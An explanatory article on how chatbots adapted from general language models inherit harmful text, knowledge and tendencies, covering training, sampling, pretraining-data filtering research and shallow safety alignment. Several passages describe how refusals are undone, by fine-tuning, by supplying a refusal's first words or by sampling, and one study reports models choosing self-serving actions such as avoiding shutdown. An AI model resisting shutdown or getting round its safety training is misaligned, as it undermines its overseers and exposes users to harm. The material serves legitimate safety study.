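# Why specialised chatbots built on general language models inherit harmful content

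## How a specialised chatbot is made from a general language model

A specialised chatbot is a conversational program that serves one field or group of users, such as patients, tenants, bank customers or schoolchildren. Most recent ones are built on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next, which it learned to do from a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. Some organisations build such a model from scratch for a single field. Stryker, in *What is a domain-specific LLM?*, an overview for IBM, calls this the most arduous route and gives the example of BloombergGPT, which has 50 billion parameters and was trained on 363 billion tokens of financial data. Most organisations adapt an existing general model instead. That model has already absorbed harmful material, including abuse, false medical claims and dangerous instructions, and some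 of it can surface in the chatbot even though the chatbot's builder supplied none of it.

Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about their medicines, such as what to do about a missed dose, whether two tablets can be taken together, and which side effects need a doctor. It expects 50,000 conversations a month. The clinic's choices in this example are typical. It starts with an open aligned model, which anyone can download and which has already had assistant and safety training.

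### From internet text to an assistant

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words that may have no meaning of their own. In Stryker's example, a general-purpose tokenizer might split the gene name BRCA1 into "B", "R", "CA" and "1". Such tokenizers also split many drug names. The model computes an internal state for each input token in each of several dozen layers, and each state can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones. The model uses the last state to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

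The numbers that govern all this computation are the model's weights, or parameters, and there are usually billions of them. Training adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next in some text receives a higher probability. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the procedure makes this sum as small as it can:

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The training loss has no term for truth or decency, so it counts a paragraph of quackery in the same way as a paragraph of pharmacology.

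Pretraining applies this procedure to trillions of tokens. Commercial developers rarely publish what they used, but the Allen Institute for AI released every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the make-up of the 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 76.1%, academic PDFs 13.6%, computer code 6.9%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%. Two much shorter stages follow, one on selected text rich in mathematics, code and question-answer pairs, the other on long documents. For the model with 32 billion parameters, the whole project took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, including about 47 days of base training. Ettinger and colleagues estimate the total cost at $2.75 million at rental prices, which is more than a clinic would spend on a medicines chatbot.

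Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a patient's question, it may produce an answer, more questions in the style of a web forum, or the rest of an advertisement for a herbal remedy. Later training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate example dialogues. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer trains it on pairs of candidate answers, shifting probability towards the better answer in each pair. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers. A person, another model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Safety training applies the same methods to harmful requests paired with refusals or careful replies.

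Together, these training stages greatly reduce unsafe answers, though not every stage does. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, put harmful requests to successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and had another language model judge the answers. On SORRY-Bench, a public set of such requests, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% and the finished assistant to 3.9%. The rate was lowest, at 3.0%, after supervised fine-tuning. It rose after DPO and fell only part of the way back after reinforcement learning. On a second set, AILuminate, the rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning but was 9.8% in the final version. Two safety-trained models from the same developer can therefore differ by a factor of two in how often they answer unsafely, even before anyone builds a chatbot on them.

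### Three ways to adapt the model

The clinic now has a general assistant and wants a medicines assistant. The cheapest way to make one is to write a system prompt, a block of instructions that the program places before every conversation. The clinic could instruct the assistant to answer only questions about medicines, use plain words and refer emergencies to the emergency number. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes prompting as adapting a model's behaviour without updating its parameters. The instructions are extra input text that changes the probabilities of the text that follows. If the clinic removes the prompt, it has the same general assistant as before.

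Retrieval also works through the input. When a patient asks about a missed dose, a search program finds relevant passages in the clinic's approved leaflets and copies them into the input before the model writes its answer. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) compares fine-tuned models with models that were only prompted. Each of its seven prompted models received a system message containing the rules, followed by a user message containing the conversation and any documents found. Retrieval keeps answers current because the clinic can replace a leaflet overnight, but it depends on the search finding the right page, and the search takes time. When the search finds nothing useful, the model can still draw on everything from pretraining.

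Fine-tuning is the only one of the three that alters weights. The clinic would collect perhaps a few thousand patient questions with answers by its pharmacists and continue training on those. In full fine-tuning every weight may move. Many builders use low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead, which need far less memory. Suppose one of the model's weight matrices, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, hence about 16.8 million entries. The builder freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then computes with

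W′ = W + BA

The two thin matrices together hold 131,072 numbers, 0.8% as many as the original matrix. W stays unchanged, so removing the adapter restores the downloaded model.

| | What changes | Main cost | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The input to every conversation | Extra tokens each time; somebody's hours for drafting | All weights |
| Retrieval | The input, with different passages for each question | Extra tokens, a search system, upkeep of the documents | All weights |
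| Low-rank adapter | A small set of added weights | Training data, a training run, a repeat when the base model changes | The original weights, underneath the adapter |
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially every weight | As for an adapter, with much more memory | No weight for certain, though most of what pretraining taught |

*Rethinking On-policy Optimization for Query Augmentation* (2025), which deals with rewriting search queries, contrasts the large one-time cost of training with the cost of prompting, which rises in proportion to the number of queries. The same contrast applies to the clinic. A system prompt of 500 tokens, read once per conversation, comes to 25 million tokens a month, and 2,500 tokens of leaflet text would add another 125 million. Fine-tuning might make part of the prompt unnecessary, but the clinic would have to pay for the training run. The cost factors in *Assessment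 of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) include an hourly charge for hosting the model, which the clinic must pay in any case because it runs an open model.

Builders often specialise a general model with a prompt alone. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with the teams behind 20 systems in production or pilot use. Fourteen of the teams used off-the-shelf models without any fine-tuning, because fine-tuning takes substantial work and must be repeated when a new version of the underlying model comes out. Of the five teams that used supervised fine-tuning, four combined the tuned model with an off-the-shelf one. In an accompanying survey, 52% of deployed systems had prompts of under 500 tokens. These systems were agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with tools, and only some of them converse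 with the public. The researchers also found their first cases through their own professional network, so the 14 in 20 figure is not an estimate for all chatbots. The findings do show that a product with its own name, logo and field of expertise may be a general model with a page of instructions. The clinic's preference for an open model is less usual, since 17 of the 20 teams used closed ones, but the paper lists regulation that forbids sharing sensitive data among the reasons for choosing an open model.

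None of the three methods deletes what the model learned in pretraining. Prompts and retrieval change no weights, and adapters leave the original weights intact. Full fine-tuning changes those weights to make the pharmacists' answers more likely, but it doesn't specifically find and remove what the model learned from the forum posts about miracle cures. Some knowledge may fade as a side effect, since further training can damage a model's general abilities, but the builder can't choose which.

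*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open-weight base models with their post-trained versions, using simple classifiers applied to the models' internal states. In every model, the classifiers could separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly, even when the statements were negated. Several base models still answered badly when asked whether a statement was true, and post-training fixed their answers. When the models were asked whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made their answers worse on average, although the information could still be read from their internal states. Laubrock concludes that post-training mainly changes how a model uses its internal representations to answer, though it also changes the representations somewhat. The experiments concerned truth and authorship, not harmful content, and mostly tested developers'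 own post-training, which is far more extensive than fine-tuning on a clinic's few thousand examples. If that much training leaves most of the earlier material in place, a light fine-tune is unlikely to erase it. It is more likely to weaken the model's refusals, which can happen even when the builder's data are harmless.

People use "guardrail" in two different ways. Yung-Chen Tang, in an article on AI safety, applies it both to safeguards that developers build in during training and to those that operate while the model runs. Latif and colleagues use it for a safety prompt that they supply during training and remove before testing. From here on, "guardrail" means a safeguard outside the model's weights: a system prompt, a topic limit, or a filter on inputs and outputs. The refusals that came with the clinic's downloaded model come from safety training. Fine-tuning can disturb those refusals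 but not a separate filter, although the filter may then have more to catch.

### Why a refusal is likely and never certain

A model's output at each step is a list of probabilities, and the program usually draws the next token from that list at random, as with a loaded die. A setting called temperature, T, controls how heavily the die is loaded. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

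Suppose someone asks the clinic's chatbot for something it should refuse, and only three tokens could come first in the answer. Their scores are 4, 1 and 0.

| First token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 4 | 99.72% | 93.6% |
| "Well" | 1 | 0.25% | 4.7% |
| "Sure" | 0 | 0.03% | 1.7% |

The scores and the weights that produce them are the same in both columns. If 100 of the month's 50,000 conversations contain such a request, the higher temperature gives about six answers a month that do not start with "Sorry", and the lower one gives about one every three and a half months. As T approaches zero, the program always takes the highest-scoring token, which engineers call greedy decoding. This removes most of the variation but is not a safeguard in itself, because greedy decoding picks "Sure" every time "Sure" has the highest score.

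Real vocabularies are far larger, and the first token does not settle the whole answer, since a reply can open with "Well" and still decline. But the toy example resembles real refusals more than it seems to, partly because safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens (shallow alignment). In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found that 87 of the 91 greedy refusals that Qwen2.5-7B gave to one set of harmful requests began with the same words, "I'm sorry, but I". They also tested seven open models with up to 27 billion parameters at a temperature of 2, well beyond what a clinic would choose. On average, 91.9% of the greedy refusals were still refusals in a single random draw. With ten draws per request, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused requests, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. When the models had answered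 a request harmlessly under greedy decoding, 0.7% to 1.4% of the random draws were harmful.

Ordinary temperatures matter more to the clinic. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, at temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge model labelled every response as refusal, partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests did not get the same label all 20 times. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose label changed across five runs rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

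A label can change because the model moved from refusing to partly answering, so a changed label does not always mean a harmful answer. Some of the changes at temperature 0 came from the judge rather than the model. Labels varied by far the most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen also found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at the highest temperature, possibly because the answers there were less coherent. Higher temperature therefore makes refusals less consistent, but does not necessarily make a chatbot more harmful on average.

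### Three things a chatbot can inherit

Tang notes that pretraining text contains bias, misinformation and hate speech along with useful knowledge, and a model learns both. "Inheriting harmful content" can mean at least three things, and a builder who confuses them will look for the fault in the wrong place.

The simplest way a specialised chatbot inherits harmful content is by repeating its training text word for word, or nearly so. For instance, a clinic's chatbot might answer a question about back pain with a supplement company's sales pitch. Someone with access to the training data could find the source by searching for the repeated text.

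Harmful knowledge is harder to identify, because a model trained on thousands of pages containing the same facts can state them in a sentence that appears on none of those pages. One such fact is how much of a common painkiller damages the liver. A parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets needs it at once, but a person in despair should get a very different reply. Removing this knowledge would make the clinic's medicines chatbot less useful.

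A harmful propensity is a tendency across many answers, and it can exist even if no single fact or sentence is wrong. The chatbot might go along with patients who have decided to stop a medicine they need, treat pain less seriously when the patient mentions a history of addiction, or comply too readily with dangerous requests. One transcript will seldom reveal such a tendency, so evaluators need to count how often the behaviour occurs over many conversations.

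Models with similar knowledge can differ greatly in their propensity to give unsafe answers, as the Olmo 3 family shows. All its 7-billion-parameter versions were built from the same base model and so from the same internet text. On SORRY-Bench, Latif and colleagues measured unsafe answers at 39.0% for the base model, 3.0% for the version that had just undergone supervised fine-tuning, and 55.7% for one that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on general tasks. These versions have different weights, so their knowledge may also differ somewhat. Latif and colleagues' test of Qwen3 rules out that explanation, because the model's "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers, can be switched on and off without changing the weights. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version, switching it on raised unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8%.

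## Choosing a base model: harmful text in the training data and what filtering removes

A chatbot inherits phrases, facts and tendencies from the text used to pretrain its base model, so the first chance to remove harmful material is before that training begins. The clinic can only choose among finished models, whose developers have already decided which text to leave out. Experiments suggest that removing more harmful text makes a model safer for some kinds of harmful content but not for others, so the most heavily filtered model is not necessarily the safest choice.

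### What web text contains and how developers screen it

A model pretrained on web text can continue even a harmless prompt with something toxic, as Saglam and Kalogerias note in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026). Ordinary cleaning leaves some harmful text in the training data. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues worked with FineWeb, a public collection of web text that its makers had already filtered with simple rules to reduce toxicity. They used language models and a small classifier to score documents from 0 to 5 for harmfulness, then turned those that scored 4 or 5 into examples of harmful requests. The requests included harassment, malware, fraud, disinformation, sexual content, physical harm and breaches of privacy.

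Blocking whole websites is the way to screen web text that takes the least effort. A developer can also use a word list and drop any document that contains too many forbidden terms. Both methods can accidentally discard a lot of usable text, and *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) presents more carefully written rules as a compromise. On the clinic's subject, for example, a word list that includes "overdose" would catch both a forum post that encourages self-harm and a poison centre's advice page.

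A classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, can sometimes tell those two pages apart. It scores each document, and the developer drops those that score above some threshold. Maini and colleagues ran two classifiers and kept the higher of the two scores, which catches more harmful documents but also wrongly flags more harmless ones. With redaction, the developer masks one passage, such as a phone number or a home address, and keeps the rest of the page.

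Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is a recent example of what a developer publishes about its training data and filtering. Beam is an open-weight model with 501.3 billion parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. English web pages supplied 35% of those tokens, web pages in other languages 5%, computer code 35.5%, and science and mathematics 23.9%. The web part began as 245 billion raw pages, and 97 billion remained after the company removed exact copies. The company also calculated that a widely used set of rules for discarding low-quality pages would have removed between 80% and 88% of the tokens in each of three fields of its web text: science, code and mathematics. Those rules target poor text, not harmful text, but the figures suggest how much other text a crude filter can remove along with its target.

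The company gives much less detail about harmful content. In its introduction, it says it filtered harmful content and personal information out of the pretraining data, but it doesn't say how much of either it removed. On the company's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. A builder can therefore learn roughly where the text came from and how the model scored on those tests, but not whether the filter removed pages about drug interactions.

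Other developers have shared no more detail. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists several leading companies that had publicly mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content. None gave precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much there was or how they checked the result. Even if a company published the percentage of documents its filter removed, readers couldn't tell from that how many harmful ones it missed.

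### Removing one subject from the training data

O'Brien and colleagues compared models trained with and without text on a dangerous subject, an experiment that companies' reports leave out. They focused on open models because outsiders can train these further, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo the safeguards that developers add after pretraining. The researchers asked whether a model that had never learned the subject would be harder to make unsafe in this way. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in a second stage with more instructive and specialised text. They left the data unfiltered for some models and removed documents related to biological weapons for others.

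The filter had two stages. In the first, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the dangerous subject, and the researchers flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. More than 90% of documents were not flagged and needed no further check. In the second, a classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents checked whether each flagged document was actually about the subject. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

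The pretraining data for the two main filtered models was screened with the word list alone, and every flagged document was dropped. The models differed only in the second stage of training.

| | Pretraining documents removed | Second-stage documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | 8.42%, by word list | 9.36%, by word list |
| Weak filter | 8.42%, by word list | 4.96%, by word list and then classifier |

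In the second-stage data, the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the word list had flagged. The researchers preferred to remove too much because they expected missing a harmful document to do more damage than losing a harmless one.

O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice exam on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this exam, compared with 25% for guessing, so they made two harder versions. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other presents each answer separately and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. On the first version, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but still somewhat better than models treated with circuit breaking, a later form of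 training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. On the second, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about it, for up to 10,000 steps. Filtering withstood this more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after pretraining. In a second test, closer to the clinic's situation, they fine-tuned the same models on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to weapons. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject did not change. Harmless fine-tuning can uncover knowledge that safeguards like circuit breaking only hide, but the filtered models had never learned the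 subject.

The protection failed when the information was in the input. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each abstract along with its question. The filtered models answered well. A model can use facts in its input that it did not learn in training, so filtering offers no protection against a harmful document that arrives through retrieval. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped here, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model on the subject and supplied the passage. They also tried to strengthen the effect of filtering by training models on deliberately false documents about the subject, but this brought no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' exam scores.

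These results are strong, but the experiment covered only one subject, measured by exam questions, in models that had no training as chat assistants and were weaker than other open models of their size. The researchers also acknowledge that removing over 8% of the documents might change a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

### Removing single tokens, with medicine as the test subject

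When a document contains one harmful paragraph, filtering by document means either discarding the harmless text too or keeping the harmful paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They could not afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they chose medicine as a stand-in subject to remove and tried to preserve biology, a closely related subject.

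A classifier labelled each token in the training text as medical or not. In one version of the method, the medical tokens stayed visible but did not count towards the training loss, so the model never learned to predict them. In the other, the researchers also replaced each medical token with a neutral placeholder. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the damage as a slowdown in computation,

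s = C / C₀

where C is the computation spent on the filtered model, and C₀ is the much smaller amount that would bring an unfiltered model to the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, s was about 30 when the researchers removed documents and over 7,000 when they removed tokens. The slowdown also grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to use the method on larger models, though 1.8 billion parameters is still small.

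The largest token-filtered models did about as well as random guessing on two medical exams, but showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. A judge model rated their answers to common health questions from the public a quarter as relevant and coherent as the unfiltered model's, and a tenth as correct.

A general model trained without medical text would be disastrous for the clinic, but nobody sells one. However, a developer who wanted to remove advice on self-poisoning might well also remove information on toxic doses, which a medicines chatbot needs to recognise an emergency. The chatbot could still read the toxic dose in a leaflet if its search found the right one. A filter on weapons biology would do the clinic little harm, since patients don't need that subject. Whether filtering makes a base model better or worse therefore depends on what the chatbot is for.

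### Removing toxic text

Toxic language is spread across many subjects, and the evidence for removing it is much weaker. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of models with 1 billion parameters. Each model received the same amount of cleaned web text, plus between 0 and 25% of its total data from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The models then continued thousands of text openings, and an automatic tool rated the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. The researchers then tried several ways of making each model less toxic.

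| What the researchers did after pretraining | Toxicity, clean text only | Toxicity, 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The scores come from ToxiGen, a set of texts about minority groups. Steering shifts some of the model's internal states away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text. The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. With steering, the benefit was greatest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data, and shrank at higher percentages.

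Li and colleagues explain this through the way a network stores concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions to represent them in, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1, they define its entanglement as the largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

An entanglement value near 1 means that changing one concept in the model also changes another. In a toy network that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, the average entanglement couldn't fall below about 0.43 under any arrangement. A feature that was rare in the training data had high entanglement, which fell as the feature became more common. Similarly, a model trained on little abuse may represent abuse in a direction shared with unrelated things, so suppressing it is harder and does more damage. Tests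 on the 1-billion-parameter models gave some support to this. Simple classifiers applied to their internal states detected toxic text slightly better on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one.

The practical benefit of the 4chan text depends on the treatment. Supervised fine-tuning, which many builders use, gained less than two points from it. Strong steering gained most, but it also raised the model's loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23, a larger increase than steering caused in the clean model. Li and colleagues also tested the models with 200 adversarial prompts. Without steering, the prompts succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the model trained with 4chan text. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%, a difference of 15 prompts. The models were tiny by current standards and were trained on at most 25.7 billion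 tokens, less than a twentieth of what the models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on. The results are a reason not to assume that cleaner text gives a safer assistant, but they don't justify preferring a model because its training data were dirty.

Maini and colleagues used a language model to rewrite each harmful web document so that it kept the information and explained the harm. In one example, a web page offering a photograph of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why the lynching happened. The researchers turned the worst documents into short educational articles and dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. They also marked harmful passages with a special tag, so that the trained model could later avoid continuations likely to produce the tag. Together, these methods reduced the harmfulness rate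 from 38.8% to 8.4% in models with 1.7 billion parameters. Scores on standard ability tests did not fall, although the models refused harmless requests modestly more often.

Removing harmful text did worse on its own. O'Brien and colleagues, who reviewed both *Safety Pretraining* and the 4chan study, report that safety-trained models built on filtered data were sometimes easier to mislead with adversarial prompts than those built on unfiltered data. They also tested the models from *Safety Pretraining* themselves and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

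### When safety material enters pretraining

If rewritten text and refusals help, a developer has to decide when to introduce them. For *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using the materials from *Safety Pretraining*. One model's training data included the rewritten documents and refusals from the start. Two others were trained on only safe text at first, with the rewritten documents and refusals added after 20% of training for one and 60% for the other. A fourth was trained on only safe text throughout.

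With ordinary random sampling, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. The pattern was similar after all four received the same assistant and safety training. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, a benign dataset unrelated to safety, and the differences became clearer. The model that started at 20% was now the safest.

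The advantage of early safety material therefore survived one round of benign fine-tuning, which matters more to the clinic than the ranking of the base models. It is less clear how late a developer can start adding this material. Sam and colleagues' abstract groups the 60% start with the best results, but they recommend starting at 0% or 20% in their detailed description of the results after fine-tuning. With the tag-based method, in which the program discards continuations likely to lead to the harmful tag, starting at 0% worked best both before and after fine-tuning. That method needs special software while the chatbot is running, so a clinic that runs the downloaded model in the usual way wouldn't get that benefit.

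The experiment provides only limited evidence about filtering. All four models started with safe text or safety material, so there is no comparison with ordinary unfiltered web text. The model trained only on safe text also differed from the others in two ways. Its pretraining data contained no harmful subjects, even in rewritten form, and it was trained on refusals only after pretraining. Either difference could explain its poor results. The models given safety material earlier also received more of it in total, although the researchers note that more of it did not always make a model safer.

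### Does filtering work for knowledge but not for propensities?

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that their success in filtering out weapons biology seemed to conflict with the studies of toxic text, and they offered an explanation that they explicitly call speculation. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. A propensity, such as writing abuse or going along with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from many kinds of text. A model may even need some exposure to harmful behaviour before later training can teach it to avoid that behaviour.

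In Rathi and Radford's medical experiment, the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. They should have been hard to train to do this if a model had to know a subject before it could learn to refuse questions about it. So the need for exposure, if it is real, doesn't seem to extend to factual subjects.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compares four models with 6.9 billion parameters whose training data differed only in its text about AI systems. Web text contains much fiction and commentary in which machines deceive people or seize power, and the researchers suspected that a model asked to act as an AI assistant might imitate these machines. To measure how the models tended to act, they used 4,174 scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one that served the AI's own interests, such as avoiding being switched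 off. In one group of scenarios, which matched subjects on which the researchers had also generated training documents, the base model trained on ordinary text chose the self-serving action 45% of the time. When the researchers removed most text about AI, the figure fell to 31%. In a second group, for which they had written no documents, it fell from 40% to 22%.

Filtering therefore changed a propensity by a good margin. It also did so in the 4chan experiment, where the untreated clean model was the less toxic one. But later training can reverse the effect of harmful text. Tice and colleagues gave one model extra documents about badly behaved AI, which raised its self-serving choices from 45% to 51%. After they put all their models through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, this model chose the self-serving action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Li and colleagues had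 seen the same reversal with toxicity. However, Tice and colleagues also found ways of adding such documents that left the model worse even after later training.

The proposal therefore needs narrowing. Removing text can make a base model less inclined to behave badly, but that improvement is a poor guide to how the model will behave once a developer has turned it into an assistant. Removing the documents behind a body of factual knowledge has a more lasting effect. Even this narrower claim rests on comparing experiments that differ in almost every other way. The studies of toxic text used models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and examined what they wrote, whereas *Deep Ignorance* used larger models without chat training and tested them with exam questions. None of these studies removed a factual subject and a type of behaviour from the same models and then trained both in the same way, which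 would be the obvious way to test the claim.

In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. Adding documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training text, reduced self-serving choices from 45% to 9% in the first group of scenarios and from 40% to 6% in the second. After the same later training, and with a system prompt asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9% for this model and 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last 10% of base-model training still gave most of the improvement, so a developer could try this without starting again. Average scores across seven ability tests fell by at most four percentage points. However, the models were choosing between two written options, which is quite different from advising a patient. A model that makes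 less self-serving choices about being switched off may not give more careful advice about codeine.

### What the clinic should ask a supplier

Filtering out the toxic dose of a painkiller would remove it for the worried parent and the person in despair alike. The difference between the replies they need is a matter of propensity, where a developer's claim to have cleaned the data counts for least. So the clinic should choose mainly on the measured behaviour of the exact version it would download, and treat information about the training data as a way of spotting gaps. These questions would help it do that:

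- Which base model is this version built on, and can we search its training data? Olmo 3 allows this, but most models don't.
- Which subjects did you filter, and did you use a word list or a classifier? "We removed harmful content" could mean anything from a list of banned websites to a careful two-stage filter.
- Did the filter cost the model any knowledge of overdoses, drug interactions or poisoning? A good score on a general exam wouldn't answer this, because a handful of missing facts would hardly affect it.
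- Did you rewrite any harmful text or add refusals during pretraining, and at what point? The small models that received such material early kept more of their safety after fine-tuning on mathematics.
- How often does this version answer harmful requests, and how often does it refuse harmless ones? A supplier who gives only the first figure may be offering a model that refuses to discuss paracetamol.
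- How do both rates change after fine-tuning on harmless data? The clinic is about to do exactly that with its pharmacists' answers, so a supplier who has never measured it is leaving the clinic to find out.

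## What safety training changes in a model and what it leaves in place

How often a model gives unsafe answers after further training on harmless data depends on what the developer's safety training changed in it. In the models that researchers have examined most closely, usually with 7 to 9 billion parameters, safety training mainly changed how an answer begins. It left the later parts of a harmful answer, and the abilities needed to write them, much closer to the base model's. Filtering the pretraining data, by contrast, can keep a model from learning a subject at all.

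### How an answer begins

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of shallow alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Others had already noticed that assistant training affects early tokens more than late ones, but Qi, Panda and colleagues connected the pattern to safety and named it. They call safety training shallow if it changes the base model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the answer, just enough to produce a basic refusal.

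Researchers put 330 harmful requests from HEx-PHI, a public test set, to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The aligned version of Gemma-7B began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable". The researchers then gave the base versions of both models the opening words of a refusal, let them write the rest, and had GPT-4 judge the result.

| Opening words supplied | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
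|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without any such help, the aligned versions gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests. Five or six words therefore closed almost the whole gap between a model with safety training and one without. The base model had presumably read a great many refusals in its pretraining text, and people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to give instructions. It could already finish a refusal and only needed a reason to start one. (The judge scored answers from 1 to 5 and the researchers counted only the 5s as harmful, so a few milder failures may be hiding in the low figures.)

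This result reveals a shortcut. A developer's training procedure could make a base model pass a safety test by raising the probability of a few opening phrases and changing nothing else. To see why that would be enough, write h for a harmful answer to the request x, and h₁ for its first token. The probability of the whole answer is

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

If training pushes the first factor to almost zero, the product is almost zero too, even if the second factor stays at 1. The harmful answer is then very unlikely, but only because the model is unlikely to start it.

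### Measuring the change token by token

The experiment with base models shows that the shortcut exists, not that developers' training takes it. To check that, Qi and colleagues compared aligned models with their base versions at each position in an answer. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ. At position t, both models receive the same request x and the same answer so far, y₁ to yₜ₋₁. Each then assigns a probability to every token v that could come next, and the divergence is

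Dₜ = Σᵥ p_aligned(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) · log [ p_aligned(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / p_base(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

It is the average log ratio of the two models' token probabilities, with more weight on tokens to which the aligned model gives higher probability. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical.

Suppose a response can begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure". The aligned model gives these words probabilities of 95% and 5%, and the base model gives them 5% and 95%. The KL divergence between the two models, using natural logarithms, is 2.65. Twenty tokens later, there are again two possible tokens. The aligned model gives them 60% and 40%, and the base model gives them 55% and 45%. The divergence is now 0.005 because the models make nearly the same predictions at this point.

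Aligned models rarely write harmful answers, so the researchers obtained them for this comparison from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards they had removed. For both the Llama and the Gemma pair, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. As a result, aligned models tend to continue a harmful answer once it has begun.

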